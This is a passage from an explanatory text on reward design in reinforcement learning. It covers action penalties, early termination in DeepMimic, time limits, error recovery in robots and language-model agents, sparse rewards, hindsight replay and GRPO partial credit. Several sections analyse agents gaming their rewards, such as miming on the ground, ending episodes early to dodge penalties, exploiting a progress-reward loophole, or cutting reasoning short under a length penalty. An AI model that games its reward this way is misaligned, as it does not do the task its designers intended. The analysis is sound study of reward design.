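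| Method | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 5.28 | 8.01 | 10.64 | – | – |
| GreedyGE | 7.94 | 12.34 | 17.49 | 23.40 | 29.81 |
| Distance reward, one attempt | 5.32 | 8.42 | 12.07 | 16.79 | 23.28 |
| Mixed reward, one attempt | 5.29 | 8.16 | 11.50 | 16.15 | 23.05 |
| Distance reward, best of 100 | 5.32 | 8.26 | 11.38 | 15.49 | 20.11 |
| Mixed reward, best of 100 | 5.28 | 8.06 | 10.97 | 14.99 | 20.62 |

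The agent trained only on distance clearly didn't learn a purely greedy procedure, since its circuits had 22 to 33 percent fewer gates than GreedyGE's. At six qubits, GreedyGE exceeded the minimum by 6.85 gates and the agent by 1.43. Training with the mixed reward lowered the agent's excess to 0.86, so the distance reward does seem to have led to some inefficient choices, but their effect was small. At eight qubits, the mixed reward's benefit was doubtful, since the distance reward gave the better result when each agent had 100 attempts.

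The tree search may have prevented much of the greediness by letting the agent consider moves beyond the next one. Cossio and colleagues varied the amount of search on the five-qubit task. With search effectively switched off, their standard network averaged 9.63 gates under the distance reward and 9.59 under the mixed one. With 50 simulated sequences per move, the averages were 8.35 and 8.11. Search reduced the gate count far more than changing the reward did, and without search the choice of reward made almost no difference. Even without search, the agent did better than GreedyGE's 12.34, so search doesn't explain all of its advantage over GreedyGE.

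The agent's incentives also depend on how the reward uses distance. Without discounting, rewards for changes in distance add up to the same total for every complete route, as in potential-based shaping. A penalty at every step for the remaining distance would give the agent a lasting reason to be greedy, because a longer route that keeps the distance low can score better than a shorter one that temporarily raises it.

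For hardware where only some qubits can interact, Cossio and colleagues switched from the distance reward to the simple reward after 80 percent of training. The average circuit then became 9 to 15 percent shorter, and 23 percent shorter on one especially difficult layout. They did not train any agent on the distance reward for the full time on these layouts, so the improvement may partly come from the extra training.

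PermAlphaCNOT, a variant that may leave the qubits in a different order, uses an explicit penalty. After the distance stage, the reward is −1 for each unfinished state and +1 for the finished one. AlphaTensor, an earlier system that searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, also applied a fixed penalty to every step.

For an agent that discounts, the explicit charge and the simple reward rank all circuits in the same order. At a discount factor of 0.99, a circuit of k gates earns 0.99ᵏ⁻¹ under the simple reward and −100 + 101 × 0.99ᵏ⁻¹ under the charge. The charge could still help an agent find its first solution, as it does in the corridor, but PermAlphaCNOT can already finish circuits when the charge begins. Cossio and colleagues didn't compare the two rewards in this variant, so we can't tell from its results whether the charge did anything the simple reward wouldn't have.

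None of these agents learned a single algorithm for all sizes. Cossio and colleagues trained a separate network for each number of qubits and each hardware layout, so they couldn't test length generalization. With seven or eight fully connected qubits, PermAlphaCNOT also had trouble with tables that were almost finished. Cossio and colleagues attribute this to its training on tables full of ones. A person following an elimination procedure would find the nearly finished tables the easiest, so the agent had apparently learned to handle the circuits it usually met, with help from search, rather than a procedure that worked on all of them.

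### A crystal that needs turning

*Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* compared its flat cost, which slowed training but led to the same final performance, with a progress reward. At step t, the progress reward was

100 (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) / (d₀ √t)

where dₜ is the angle still separating the crystal from its target and d₀ is the angle at the start. Reaching the target within 50 steps earned another 100, as it did under the flat cost.

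Dividing by √t makes early progress worth more, which encourages a quick approach, but forward and backward moves no longer cancel. If the agent turns the crystal a tenth of the way towards the target on its first step and back again on the second, it gains 10 points and loses only 7.1. Repeating this for all 50 steps would earn about 5 points. The loophole is probably harmless here because the reward for finishing is 100, but with a small final reward it could have produced another agent that went back and forth.

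The conditions favoured the flat cost. The agent could turn the crystal by up to 10 degrees about each of two axes per step, and it only had to come within 5 degrees of the target. The published comparison uses a cubic crystal, the most symmetrical of the three types studied. Several of its orientations count as correct, and agents needed the fewest steps with it. A first success is much harder to reach in a task like the full abacus.

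### Charging a language model for length

A designer can apply the same kind of penalty to a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The actions are then tokens, the words and parts of words that the model produces one at a time. A simple reward can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty c for each token.

The size of c determines how much accuracy the model should give up for brevity. Suppose it can answer 90 percent of questions correctly using 4,000 tokens each, or 65 percent using 1,000. If c is 0.0001 per token, the average reward is 0.50 for the long answers and 0.55 for the short ones, so training favours the short, less accurate answers. If c is 0.00001, the averages are 0.86 and 0.64, and training favours the long answers. The two averages are equal when c is about 0.00008.

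Penalizing length also causes a problem on hard questions if the training method compares several attempts at the same question. When all of them are wrong, the shortest gets the highest score, so the model learns to stop sooner on questions that may need more work. Penalizing length only in correct answers avoids this, because all the wrong ones then score zero. There is still a trade-off between accuracy and length, since with the larger penalty the short answers in the example would still score higher, at 0.585 compared with 0.54.

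AlphaCNOT's training order suggests another precaution, introducing the penalty only after the model can solve the problems. Even then, a per-token penalty rewards the model for skipping any steps it doesn't need to reach the right answer, much like the carry-mark shortcut on the addition machine. The penalty is therefore a poor fit when the designer wants the model to learn to write out every step of a procedure.

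## Ending the attempt at the first mistake: simulated acrobats that fall

An action penalty subtracts a little reward at every step. Early termination subtracts nothing, but it ends the episode when the agent makes a mistake, so the agent loses all the reward it could still have earned. The effect is easiest to see in physical simulations, where the mistake is usually a fall.

*DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) used PPO to train simulated characters to copy recorded movements, from walking to backflips. Thirty times a second, the character sets target angles for its joints and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for matching the recording at that moment. Joint angles make up 65 percent of the reward, joint speeds 10 percent, the positions of the hands and feet 15 percent, and the body's centre of mass 10 percent. An episode of a repeating movement such as walking lasts up to 20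 seconds but ends immediately if a body part such as the torso or head touches the ground.

The characters also started each episode at a random point in the recording, which let them practise landing a backflip before they could jump. A backflip takes about 52 decisions, so a character that always started at the beginning and had a 5 percent chance of falling at each decision would reach the end only 7 percent of the time.

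### Miming on the ground

Peng and colleagues removed early termination and the varied starts one at a time. They tested every character from a fixed start with termination switched off, so the scores are comparable. In the table, 1 is the highest possible score.

| Training | Walk | Backflip | Sideflip | Spinkick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination and varied starts | 0.980 | 0.791 | 0.823 | 0.848 |
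| Termination only | 0.981 | 0.730 | 0.717 | 0.858 |
| Varied starts only | 0.974 | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.358 |

Removing termination cut the scores for the three acrobatic movements by more than half but hardly affected walking. Without it, a character could fall over and still earn some reward by imitating the movement on the ground. This is possible because three quarters of the reward depends on joint angles and speeds, which a character can partly match in any position.

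Removing the varied starts had a much smaller effect on the scores, but the scores are misleading. The character that always began its backflip from the same pose never learned to turn over in the air. It made a small backward hop and stayed upright. This scored 0.730, compared with 0.791 for a real flip, so the difference was obvious only from watching the motion.

Ending the episode at a fall may have encouraged the character to hop instead of flip. Over 600 steps, hopping at 0.73 per step earns 438 and flipping at 0.79 earns 474. If a bad first landing ends the episode after 45 steps, the flip earns only about 36. Even if one good landing guaranteed the rest of the episode, flipping would earn more on average only if the character landed it more than about 92 percent of the time. A beginner can't land that reliably, but varied starts let it practise the landing separately.

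Most of these scores come from a single training run, although Peng and colleagues saw the same behaviour in several. They give no final score for a character trained with neither early termination nor varied starting poses, so the table doesn't show how much termination helps when every episode begins in the same pose.

### Lost reward and better practice

Peng and colleagues give two reasons why termination works. The first is that a fallen character earns no reward for the rest of the episode. Suppose a character earns 0.8 per step while upright and 0.37 while imitating the motion on the ground. Without termination, falling after 10 steps of a 600-step episode earns 226 in total, and falling after 60 steps earns 248, only 10 percent more. With termination, the totals are 8 and 48, a sixfold increase.

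Second, ending the episode at a fall changes which situations the character practises. If a beginner falls after one second of a 20-second episode and the episode continues, 95 percent of its experience is struggling on the ground, and the network uses much of its capacity on states irrelevant to the movement. If the episode ends at the fall, the same 20 seconds (600 steps) contain 20 new attempts.

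The experiment can't separate these two effects because removing termination removes both. A designer could test the first alone by letting the episode continue after a fall but giving no reward for the rest of it.

An agent whose attempts end at the first mistake learns nothing about what to do after one. On the addition machine, an agent whose episodes end at the first wrong digit would never have a reason to use the erase action. Peng and colleagues worked around this by training separate policies on recordings of people getting up. A program chose among the policies by their estimated returns and switched to the right one when a character fell.

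### When a quick end pays

Ending the episode at a mistake discourages mistakes only if the agent loses future reward, and an abacus agent facing a long stretch without reward might have none to lose. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 0.1, reaching a goal 40 steps away earns a reward of 1, and a crash carries a penalty of 1 and ends the episode. Without discounting, finishing returns −3 and crashing on the first step returns −1.1, so the best policy is to crash immediately. With a step penalty of 0.01, finishing returns 0.6 and crashing returns −1.01. Crashing is better whenever the step penalty exceeds about 0.051. The designer could also keep the step penalty at 0.1 and make finishing better by raising the crash penalty above 2.9.

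The same applies to the acrobats. If the designer subtracted 1 from every reward, so that a perfect match earned 0 and anything else less than 0, the poses would still rank in the same order. But a good backflip would now return about −126 over 600 steps, while a fall within the first 10 steps would return no less than −10, so the character would do best to throw itself to the floor. Subtracting a constant is harmless when all episodes have the same length, but here the agent can shorten an episode by falling.

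*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes a case of this from a coworker who was training an agent to navigate a room. Leaving the room ended the episode without a penalty. Negative rewards were common and positive ones hard to reach, so the agent learned to walk straight out and finish with 0. Irpan warns that the account is second-hand and that he hadn't seen a video, but the incentive is the same as in the calculation above. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a related result for a class of idealized agents, which seek their own end if their rewards are negative and avoid it if their rewards are positive.

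### Rewards learned from an expert

A designer has less control over the reward's sign when a program learns the reward. In adversarial imitation learning, a network called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's moves from the agent's, and the agent gets a higher reward for moves that look like the expert's. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a move came from the expert, two common rewards are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the choice between them can matter as much as anything the discriminator learns.

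In their example, an expert goes from a start to a middle state and then to the goal. An agent copies it but goes back to the start once before finishing. Under the positive reward, the first step earns 0.3, the last earns 0.477 and the step back earns almost nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.77 and the detour has a return of 1.06, because the agent collects the 0.3 twice. The discriminator correctly classifies the step back as unlike the expert's behavior, but a reward that can't go below zero can't penalize it.

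The same bias helps in tasks where survival matters. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent to control it using an untrained discriminator that gave 0.5 for every move, so each step earned the same positive reward. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstrations. Ending the episode at a fall and giving a constant reward were enough to teach it to stay up, so a good score on such a task is weak evidence that an agent has learned to imitate the expert.

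A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. Early in training, though, the discriminator easily recognizes the agent's clumsy moves, so nearly all rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly end their episodes early to avoid further penalties instead of imitating the expert. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), however, argues that agents can overcome both survival bias and termination bias if rewards can take either sign. Both accounts may be right if agents end fewer episodes early as they improve, but an agent that keeps ending them early gathers little experience to learn from.

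*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* solves this by giving the end of an episode a learned value instead of zero. After the last step, the agent enters an extra state that it never leaves, and the discriminator learns a reward for that state. If the reward there is rₐ, ending the episode is worth γrₐ/(1 − γ), or −4.95 at γ = 0.99 and rₐ = −0.05. The agent earns reward for reaching the extra state if the expert spends time there after finishing quickly, but has no incentive to reach it if the expert never falls and so never shows the state after a fall.

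In a test with a simulated robot arm, an agent with the positive reward completely failed to learn from 600 human demonstrations, while one with the extra state learned quickly. The second agent also used a different training method, but other tests changed only how the end was treated. The drawback, as *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out, is that a task with a natural end becomes endless, and the designer has to add the extra states to the environment.

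### When the clock runs out

Programs also stop episodes after a fixed number of steps, and many learning methods treat this like a fall. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step and could continue forever, with γ = 0.99. Every state then has a value of 100. If the program stops the episode and the learning method counts no reward after that, the last state gets a value of 1 instead of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The same state therefore gets a higher value early in an episode than late in one, and an agent whose input doesn't include the time step learns an average of the two.

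In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue that the agent should see how much time remains if the time limit is part of the task. If the limit exists only to give the agent varied experience in training, they argue that the learner should add the estimated value of the last state, as it would after any other step.

A small example shows why an agent may need to know how much time is left. The agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump, which earns 1 but lands it in a trap where it loses 1 per step. The best plan is to jump only on the last step. An agent that can't see the time left can't learn this, and the best it can do is wait forever.

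In another example, the agent moves on a grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move reduces the reward by 1, and an episode lasts only three steps. An agent that is given the remaining time goes to the nearest goal if it can get there in time and otherwise stays put. An agent that treats the limit as a true end but isn't given the remaining time heads for the nearest goal even when it is out of reach. When the learner adds the value of the last state, the agent heads for the goal worth 50 from anywhere on the grid, which is the right policy if time is unlimited.

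The two treatments also led to different behaviour in Hopper. When the agent was told that only 300 steps counted, it threw itself forward just before the end, which gained a little more distance but was a bad way to keep hopping. When the learner added the value of the last state, it trained on episodes of only 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million steps. Without either correction and without discounting, PPO produced an agent that stood still and collected the bonus for staying alive.

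If an algorithm should work on inputs of any length, the step limit is usually only a training device, so the learner should not treat step 200 as the end of the task. Pardo and colleagues note that their correction also works for other endings that the designer imposes. In principle, a designer could therefore stop an acrobat's episode at a fall to save time but still count the estimated value of lying there, which would isolate the practice effect. The estimate might be poor, though, because the character would have no experience of what happens after a fall.

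### Robots that get time to stand up

Ending an attempt at a large error remains common. *TaskNPoint* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to hit a tennis ball, stops an attempt when a tracked body part drops more than 0.25 metres below its height in the recording. Other recent papers give the robot time to recover.

In *Stubborn*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to follow recorded movements, and ended episodes at random after a fall rather than immediately. Each step had a 0.5 percent chance of ending the episode while the robot's height was off by more than 0.25 metres or its orientation by more than 90 degrees. At 50 steps per second, a robot that stayed down had four seconds on average before the episode ended. They compared this with a fixed window, which ended the episode after 200 bad steps in a row, and with a version without the random ending, which apparently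 stopped at the first bad step.

Each version of the robot was pushed hard 40 times during a dance. The version trained without the random ending got back to within 0.15 metres of the recording 55 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the version with the random ending and 97.5 percent for the one with the fixed window. The last two differ by only three trials, but both are far above the first. These figures come from one dance and apparently one training run per version.

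The fixed window had a side effect that the recovery test didn't measure. The robot sometimes stood still while the recording moved past a difficult part, then joined in again. It could do this because it had 200 safe steps before the deadline, whereas under the random rule every bad step carried some risk.

When errors never ended an attempt, the robot's average position error rose from 48.91 to 56.26 millimetres. Its joint-angle error was the lowest of all the versions, apparently because it tended towards simpler movements that were easier to hold. Like the characters that mimed on the ground, it scored well on one part of the task without doing the whole task.

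Yang and colleagues got recovery without a special reward for standing up, but *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) found that extra time wasn't enough. Its robots began some episodes already lying down. With no tolerance, those episodes ended after one step. With three seconds of tolerance, they ran for the full three seconds, but the robots didn't stand up. The robots learned to stand only when the designers also rewarded height and upright orientation, and training then took about 16,000 rounds, compared with 2,500 for following the movement alone. The starting positions may explain the disagreement. Yang's robots started in poses from the recording and presumably often stumbled slightly before falling completely, which gave them easier recoveries to learn first.

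### Errors in language-model agents

Designers of language-model agents that use tools must also decide whether a faulty command should end the attempt. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) trained an agent under a rule that ended the episode at any such error. At test time, the designers instead repaired badly formatted commands automatically where they could, and otherwise returned an error message and let the agent continue. The average reward rose only from 0.6986 to 0.7107. This doesn't show how much the agent would have gained from practising recovery, because the rule changed only after training.

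Reinforcement learning can improve recovery from errors. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a model before and after training on 191 unfinished attempts that contained a failed tool call. The model corrected the error in its next action 27.2 percent of the time before training and 41.4 percent after. About half of the attempts came from the untrained version and half from the trained one, so the test didn't use only the trained model's own mistakes. It also didn't compare training that ends an attempt at an error with training that lets the attempt continue.

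An agent seems to learn fairly specific lessons from one recovery. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already made one error in a task recovered from 76.0 percent of later errors of the same type but only 47.5 percent of errors of a different type. They completed 60.0 percent of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0 percent when they recovered from some and 20.6 percent when they recovered from none. Errors in easier tasks are probably also easier to fix, so recovery may not account for the whole difference.

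*MiRL* (2026) starts training attempts just before recorded mistakes to control what the agent practises, much as Peng and colleagues started a character in the middle of a backflip. The agent earns a reward only if it passes the task's tests and avoids the recorded type of mistake. An agent that repeats the mistake and then repairs it therefore earns no reward, even if the final result is correct.

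## Learning procedures from a final reward alone

The abacus agent almost stopped learning when its only positive reward was one point per digit, and nobody tried training it with a single reward for a finished sum. Other agents have learned to sort lists, add long numbers and solve equations with a reward given only at the end of an attempt. Their designers made early successes likely in other ways, or had the agents learn from failed attempts.

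### Sorting with a library of small programs

Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning*, trained an agent called AlphaNPI to carry out bubble sort, which passes through a list from left to right, swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats until the list is sorted. The agent has two pointers and can move either one a step left or right, swap the elements under them, or stop. Earlier networks of this type learned from execution traces, complete records of the steps to take. An attempt to train simple recursive networks of this type with REINFORCE had failed.

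Pierrot and colleagues replaced the traces with a library of six programs for the agent to learn.

| Level | Program | What it must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | RSHIFT, LSHIFT | Move both pointers one place right or left |
| 1 | COMPSWAP | Put two neighbouring elements in order |
| 2 | BUBBLE | Make one pass through the list |
| 2 | RESET | Return both pointers to the left end |
| 3 | BUBBLESORT | Sort the list |

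Each program has a pre-condition, which must hold before it can start, and a post-condition, which the training code checks when the agent stops. The reward is 1 if the post-condition holds and 0 otherwise. Training starts with level 1 and moves up a level once the average reward for every program so far reaches 0.97. The agent can then call the programs it has learned as if they were single actions.

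Calling procedures instead of basic actions makes the search much shorter. Pierrot and colleagues count 245 basic actions to sort seven elements, but only 14 calls to BUBBLE and RESET. RSHIFT takes only three actions, two moves and a stop, so an agent choosing at random among the six basic actions would find one of its two shortest solutions about once in 108 attempts.

Tree search makes success even more likely. Before each action in training, the agent simulates 200 continuations, guided by the network's action probabilities and its estimates of the final reward. The network then learns to imitate the search's choices, which gives it a training target for every action even though the reward comes only at the end. If a subprogram fails, the training program discards the whole attempt, because the calling program's own actions may have been correct.

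### What the search contributed

Pierrot and colleagues trained an iterative version on lists of two to seven elements and a recursive version, in which programs can also call themselves, on lists of two to four. The table shows how often each version correctly sorted longer lists, using 40 random lists at each length.

| Version | 10 elements | 20 elements | 60 elements | 100 elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
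| Iterative, with search | 100% | 100% | 95% | 40% |
| Iterative, without search | 85% | 85% | 40% | 10% |
| Recursive, with search | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recursive, without search | 70% | 60% | 35% | 10% |

The iterative version may need close to 100 passes for a list of 100 elements. If each pass worked 99 percent of the time, 100 passes would all work only 37 percent of the time. In the recursive version, the environment presents a shorter part of the list whenever a program calls itself, so the number of steps within each call stays the same however long the list is.

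Neither version was reliable without the search, which used only five simulations per action in these tests, so the sorting networks hadn't fully learned the procedure themselves. The search can simulate stopping and check whether the post-condition would hold, which means it still uses the reward test after training. It also needs a model of the environment, which is easy to provide for a list of numbers but much harder for a robot.

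### How much the subprograms give away

Without the library, search and a final reward weren't enough for AlphaNPI to learn to sort reliably. When Pierrot and colleagues trained it on lists of up to four elements using only basic actions, it sorted 94 percent of three-element lists, 42 percent of four-element lists and 1 percent of six-element lists, even with search. This test removed the short action sequences, the separate rewards and the training by levels all at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered most.

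The library is a form of graded reward, because the agent earns a reward for a correct shift, a correct comparison and a correct pass, although it practises each as a separate task. Pierrot and colleagues describe this as telling the agent what to do instead of how. That description fits BUBBLE, where the agent must work out for itself how to combine shifts and comparisons.

It is less convincing for BUBBLESORT. The pre-conditions allow BUBBLE only when both pointers are at the left end, and RESET only when they aren't. The search favours calls to programs near the caller's level, which encourages the agent to alternate between these two. The agent's input also includes a flag that shows whether the list is sorted, so the agent has little left to learn at the top level except to stop when the flag changes.

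This trade-off may suit a designer who wants to teach a known algorithm, because six tests are easier to write than a full set of traces and leave the agent some freedom within each part. But dividing the task into passes and resets already specifies most of bubble sort, so the result is weak evidence that an agent could discover a sorting algorithm from a final reward.

Recursive solutions also earned the same final reward as other solutions that worked. On small problems the search tended to find solutions without recursion, so Pierrot and colleagues subtracted 0.9 from the reward whenever a program meant to be recursive didn't call itself.

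They used the same approach for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. They trained the agent on two disks, with 1,500 simulations per action, and tested it on up to 12 disks. A 12-disk puzzle takes at least 4,095 moves. The agent solved every test puzzle, with or without search.

Pierrot and colleagues proved that the learned procedure for the Tower of Hanoi works for any number of disks, under certain conditions. The agent sees only five yes-or-no facts, such as whether a particular move is possible, and the environment sets aside the largest disk whenever the agent calls itself. A puzzle with three or more disks therefore looks the same to the agent as one with two. If the agent can solve the one-disk puzzle, and solves the two-disk puzzle with a particular sequence of eight actions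 that includes two recursive calls, the same eight actions solve every larger puzzle. The proof doesn't cover agents that learned a different sequence for two disks, but Pierrot and colleagues say that agents often learn this one.

### Favouring successes that were unlikely

Nachum, Norouzi and Schuurmans (2016), in *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards*, gave their agents no subprograms and no search. Most of their tasks resemble those of the tape study, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers on a grid, but the agent also had to learn from reward which digits to write.

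In these tasks, each correct symbol adds 1 to the agent's score. A wrong symbol subtracts 0.5, running out of time subtracts 1, and either one ends the episode. The agent receives only the total, after the episode ends. This total includes partial credit, so nine correct digits followed by a mistake earn 8.5, but it doesn't show which actions earned the points. Training began with short inputs, which are easier to complete correctly by chance.

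Their method, UREX, adds a term to the usual policy-gradient update that favours under-appreciated attempts, meaning those with a high reward relative to the probability the policy gave them. The agent makes ten attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets a weight proportional to

exp(r/τ) / π

where r is its reward, π is the probability of its whole action sequence, and τ is 0.1. With this τ, one more correct symbol multiplies the weight by about 22,000, so attempts with the highest reward usually get nearly all of it. If two attempts earn the same reward and one was 100 times less likely, that one gets 100 times the weight. When all ten earn the same, the usual update is zero because it compares each attempt with the average. The extra term still raises the probability of the rarest attempts, so the agent keeps trying new sequences.

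With the best settings for each method, UREX learned to add in all five runs, a policy-gradient method that encourages randomness in general succeeded in one, and Q-learning succeeded in none. Only Q-learning received a reward after each symbol, so more frequent reward didn't make up for a weaker learning method. UREX was sensitive to its settings, however. When Nachum and colleagues varied them, only 30 percent of its 60 addition runs succeeded.

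Five of those 60 agents added random numbers of up to 2,000 digits without a mistake, after training on inputs of at most 33 characters. The numbers were in base 3, and in 100 random sums of that length a carry would seldom run through more than about ten columns.

Another task was to find a number in a sorted array. Binary search does this by repeatedly halving the range, but none of the agents learned it properly. The successful ones halved the range a few times and then checked the remaining positions one by one. The reward for finding the number at step t in an array of n numbers was 10(1 − t/(2n + 1)). In a printed example with 512 numbers, the agent took 32 steps and earned 9.69. Binary search would have taken at most 19 steps and earned at least 9.81. The reward favoured binary search by so little that it gave the agent almost no incentive to learn it.

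### An agent that solves equations

In *Symbolic Equation Solving via Reinforcement Learning*, Dabelow and Ueda (2024) trained an agent with deep Q-learning to solve linear equations such as 3x + 2c = x + 4 for x. The agent uses a calculator with a stack, which holds a few terms in order. It can copy a term from the equation to the stack, push a constant such as −1, combine the top terms, and add the top term to both sides or multiply both sides by it. To remove x from the right-hand side, it can copy x, push −1, multiply them, and add the result to both sides.

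The agent received a reward of 3 when x stood alone on one side of the equation, minus up to 1 for terms left on the stack and 0.25 for each assumption it made, such as c + 1 ≠ 0. In most runs it also lost 0.25 whenever it pushed a term onto a full stack, so the reward didn't come entirely at the end, but the agent never earned anything for partial progress.

The calculator helped the agent in some of the ways a graded reward might have. It blocked invalid actions and simplified every expression automatically, so the agent couldn't make an algebraic mistake. The training equations had whole-number coefficients from −10 to 10, so about one in a hundred needed only a single operation on both sides, like x + 3 = 5. These equations probably supplied many of the first successes. The agent succeeded only sporadically for about five million updates, and then its success rate rose to nearly 100 percent.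 After further training on equations with fractional coefficients, it solved at least 99.8 percent of equations of either kind.

Equations that included the symbol c were harder, and Dabelow and Ueda had to adjust the training problems several times. They then trained a second agent to set the problems. This agent earned a reward if the first agent failed and received a small penalty for each step it took to build the equation, so it looked for the simplest equation that the first agent couldn't yet solve. Training the first agent on these problems and then on random ones raised its lowest success rate on any test set from 86.5 to 94.2 percent.

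Training remained fragile. In one group of runs, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 cut the best success rate from 93 to 15 percent.

The agent trained on complex numbers usually began by removing x from one side, which left an equation of the form a + bx = d. It then subtracted a and divided by b, with no clear preference for which it did first. Both orders are correct, and the reward did not favour the one that schools usually teach.

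*Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (O'Keeffe, 2026) extended this line of work to nonlinear equations, some of which require a substitution such as completing the square. A separate component, trained on examples, supplies the substitution, and the agent learns from reward when to use it. For quadratic, cubic and quartic equations, a one-line rule did at least as well as the agent. The agent's timing helped only on a family of exponential equations, where the agent solved 75 percent of the held-out examples and the obvious rule solved none.

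### Learning from missed targets

The learners described so far need some attempts to go well. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to learn from attempts that all fail. Suppose a robot tries to push a box to point A, but the box ends up at point B. The training program stores the attempt twice, as a failure to reach A and as a success at reaching B. The agent receives the goal as part of its input, so what it learns about reaching B can help it reach A later.

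"Hindsight Experience Replay" first tested its method on a row of bits, where the agent flips one bit at a time to match a target row. The agent received a reward of −1 at every step until the rows matched. A deep Q-network alone could solve this task for up to 13 bits, and with hindsight replay it could solve it for up to 50.

A simulated robot arm then had to learn to push a box, slide a puck to a target out of reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The reward was 0 if the object was close enough to its target and −1 otherwise. The learning method, DDPG, is similar to Q-learning but handles continuous movements. DDPG alone solved none of the tasks. With hindsight replay and the best choice of substitute goals, it solved all three almost perfectly.

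In the lifting task, half of the training episodes started with the box already in the robot's grip to make learning easier. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) reports that without this help, hindsight replay always failed on one task, apparently this one. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that the help was unnecessary if some targets were on the table.

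Hindsight replay works when the agent's goal is to reach a particular state. It is harder to apply to an algorithm such as addition, where the correct answer also depends on the input. If an agent on the addition machine answers 734 to 476 + 358, the attempt shows how to write 734, but not how to add those two numbers correctly.

### Why distance was a poor reward

Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the binary reward with several based on distance. Some rewarded the agent for reducing the distance between the object and its target, and others penalized it for the remaining distance. None of them led to success on any task, with or without hindsight replay. Rescaling the distances and encouraging the gripper to approach the object didn't help either.

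They suggest two explanations. One is that the distance reward differs too much from the condition for success. In the pushing task, the box had to end within 7 centimetres of its target. Suppose one policy always leaves it 8 centimetres away, while another leaves it 1 centimetre away in four attempts out of five and 30 centimetres away in the fifth. The second policy succeeds 80 percent of the time and the first never does, but a penalty on squared distance favours the first, because its average squared distance is 64, compared with 181 for the second.

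Andrychowicz and colleagues' other explanation is that the distance reward penalizes clumsy attempts and so discourages exploration. Suppose the box starts 20 centimetres from its target, and a beginner's push is equally likely to leave it 10 or 30 centimetres away. The average squared distance is 500 after a push and 400 if the robot leaves the box alone. Some agents in their experiments learned not to touch the box. Under the binary reward, a bad push earns the same reward as leaving the box where it is.

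These rewards also replaced the task's own reward instead of being added to it, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping didn't apply.

### Where dense reward did better

Later results were less one-sided. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) compared dense and sparse rewards on similar arm tasks and on tasks with a simulated hand. With hindsight replay, sparse reward worked best, but on the arm tasks agents could also learn from dense reward. Without hindsight replay, dense reward was usually easier to learn from.

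Plappert and colleagues give two reasons for the advantage of sparse reward. The critic's task is simpler, because it only has to distinguish success from failure instead of predicting distances and angles. Dense reward can also push the agent towards a direct but poor strategy, such as turning an object towards its target position before gripping it properly.

*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) likewise found that hindsight replay alone often failed with dense reward. But it adds that dense reward lets agents learn from fewer samples on most tasks, which matters for physical robots.

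Mohtasib, Neumann and Cuayáhuitl (2021), in *A Study on Dense and Sparse (Visual) Rewards in Robot Policy Learning*, tested four learning methods on four simulated tasks without hindsight replay. The average success rate was 77 percent with dense reward and 63.25 percent with sparse reward. Most of this gap came from two of the 16 combinations of method and task. On one reaching task, TD3 succeeded 98 percent of the time with dense reward and 8 percent with sparse reward. On another, PPO's success rates were 90 and 4 percent. In the other 14 combinations, dense reward led by only about 3 percentage points on average.

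## Language models that learn new algorithms from partial test scores

When a language model writes a program, a computer can run tests on it and turn the results into a reward. A full-pass reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A per-test reward is the share of tests the program passes. This is a progress reward, although the model receives it only after finishing the program. The choice between them matters most on problems that the model never solves, because a full-pass reward is then 0 for every attempt, including those that came closer.

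### When every attempt scores zero

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method often used for language models, works without a critic. The model attempts each problem several times, and the method compares the attempts with one another. The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is its reward, μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Every token in an attempt shares its advantage.

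Suppose all four attempts in a group earn 0. No attempt differs from the average, so the model doesn't change. The model also wouldn't change if all four attempts were perfect.

Now suppose the same four programs passed 0, 20, 20 and 60 percent of the tests. The full-pass rewards are still all zero, but the per-test rewards are 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.218, so the advantages are −1.15, −0.23, −0.23 and +1.61. The method makes programs like the fourth more likely, even though the fourth is wrong.

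GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so shrinking all the rewards by the same factor doesn't change the advantages. Rewards of 0, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06 give the same advantages as 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. A designer therefore can't weaken the effect of partial credit just by making it smaller, at least while every attempt fails.

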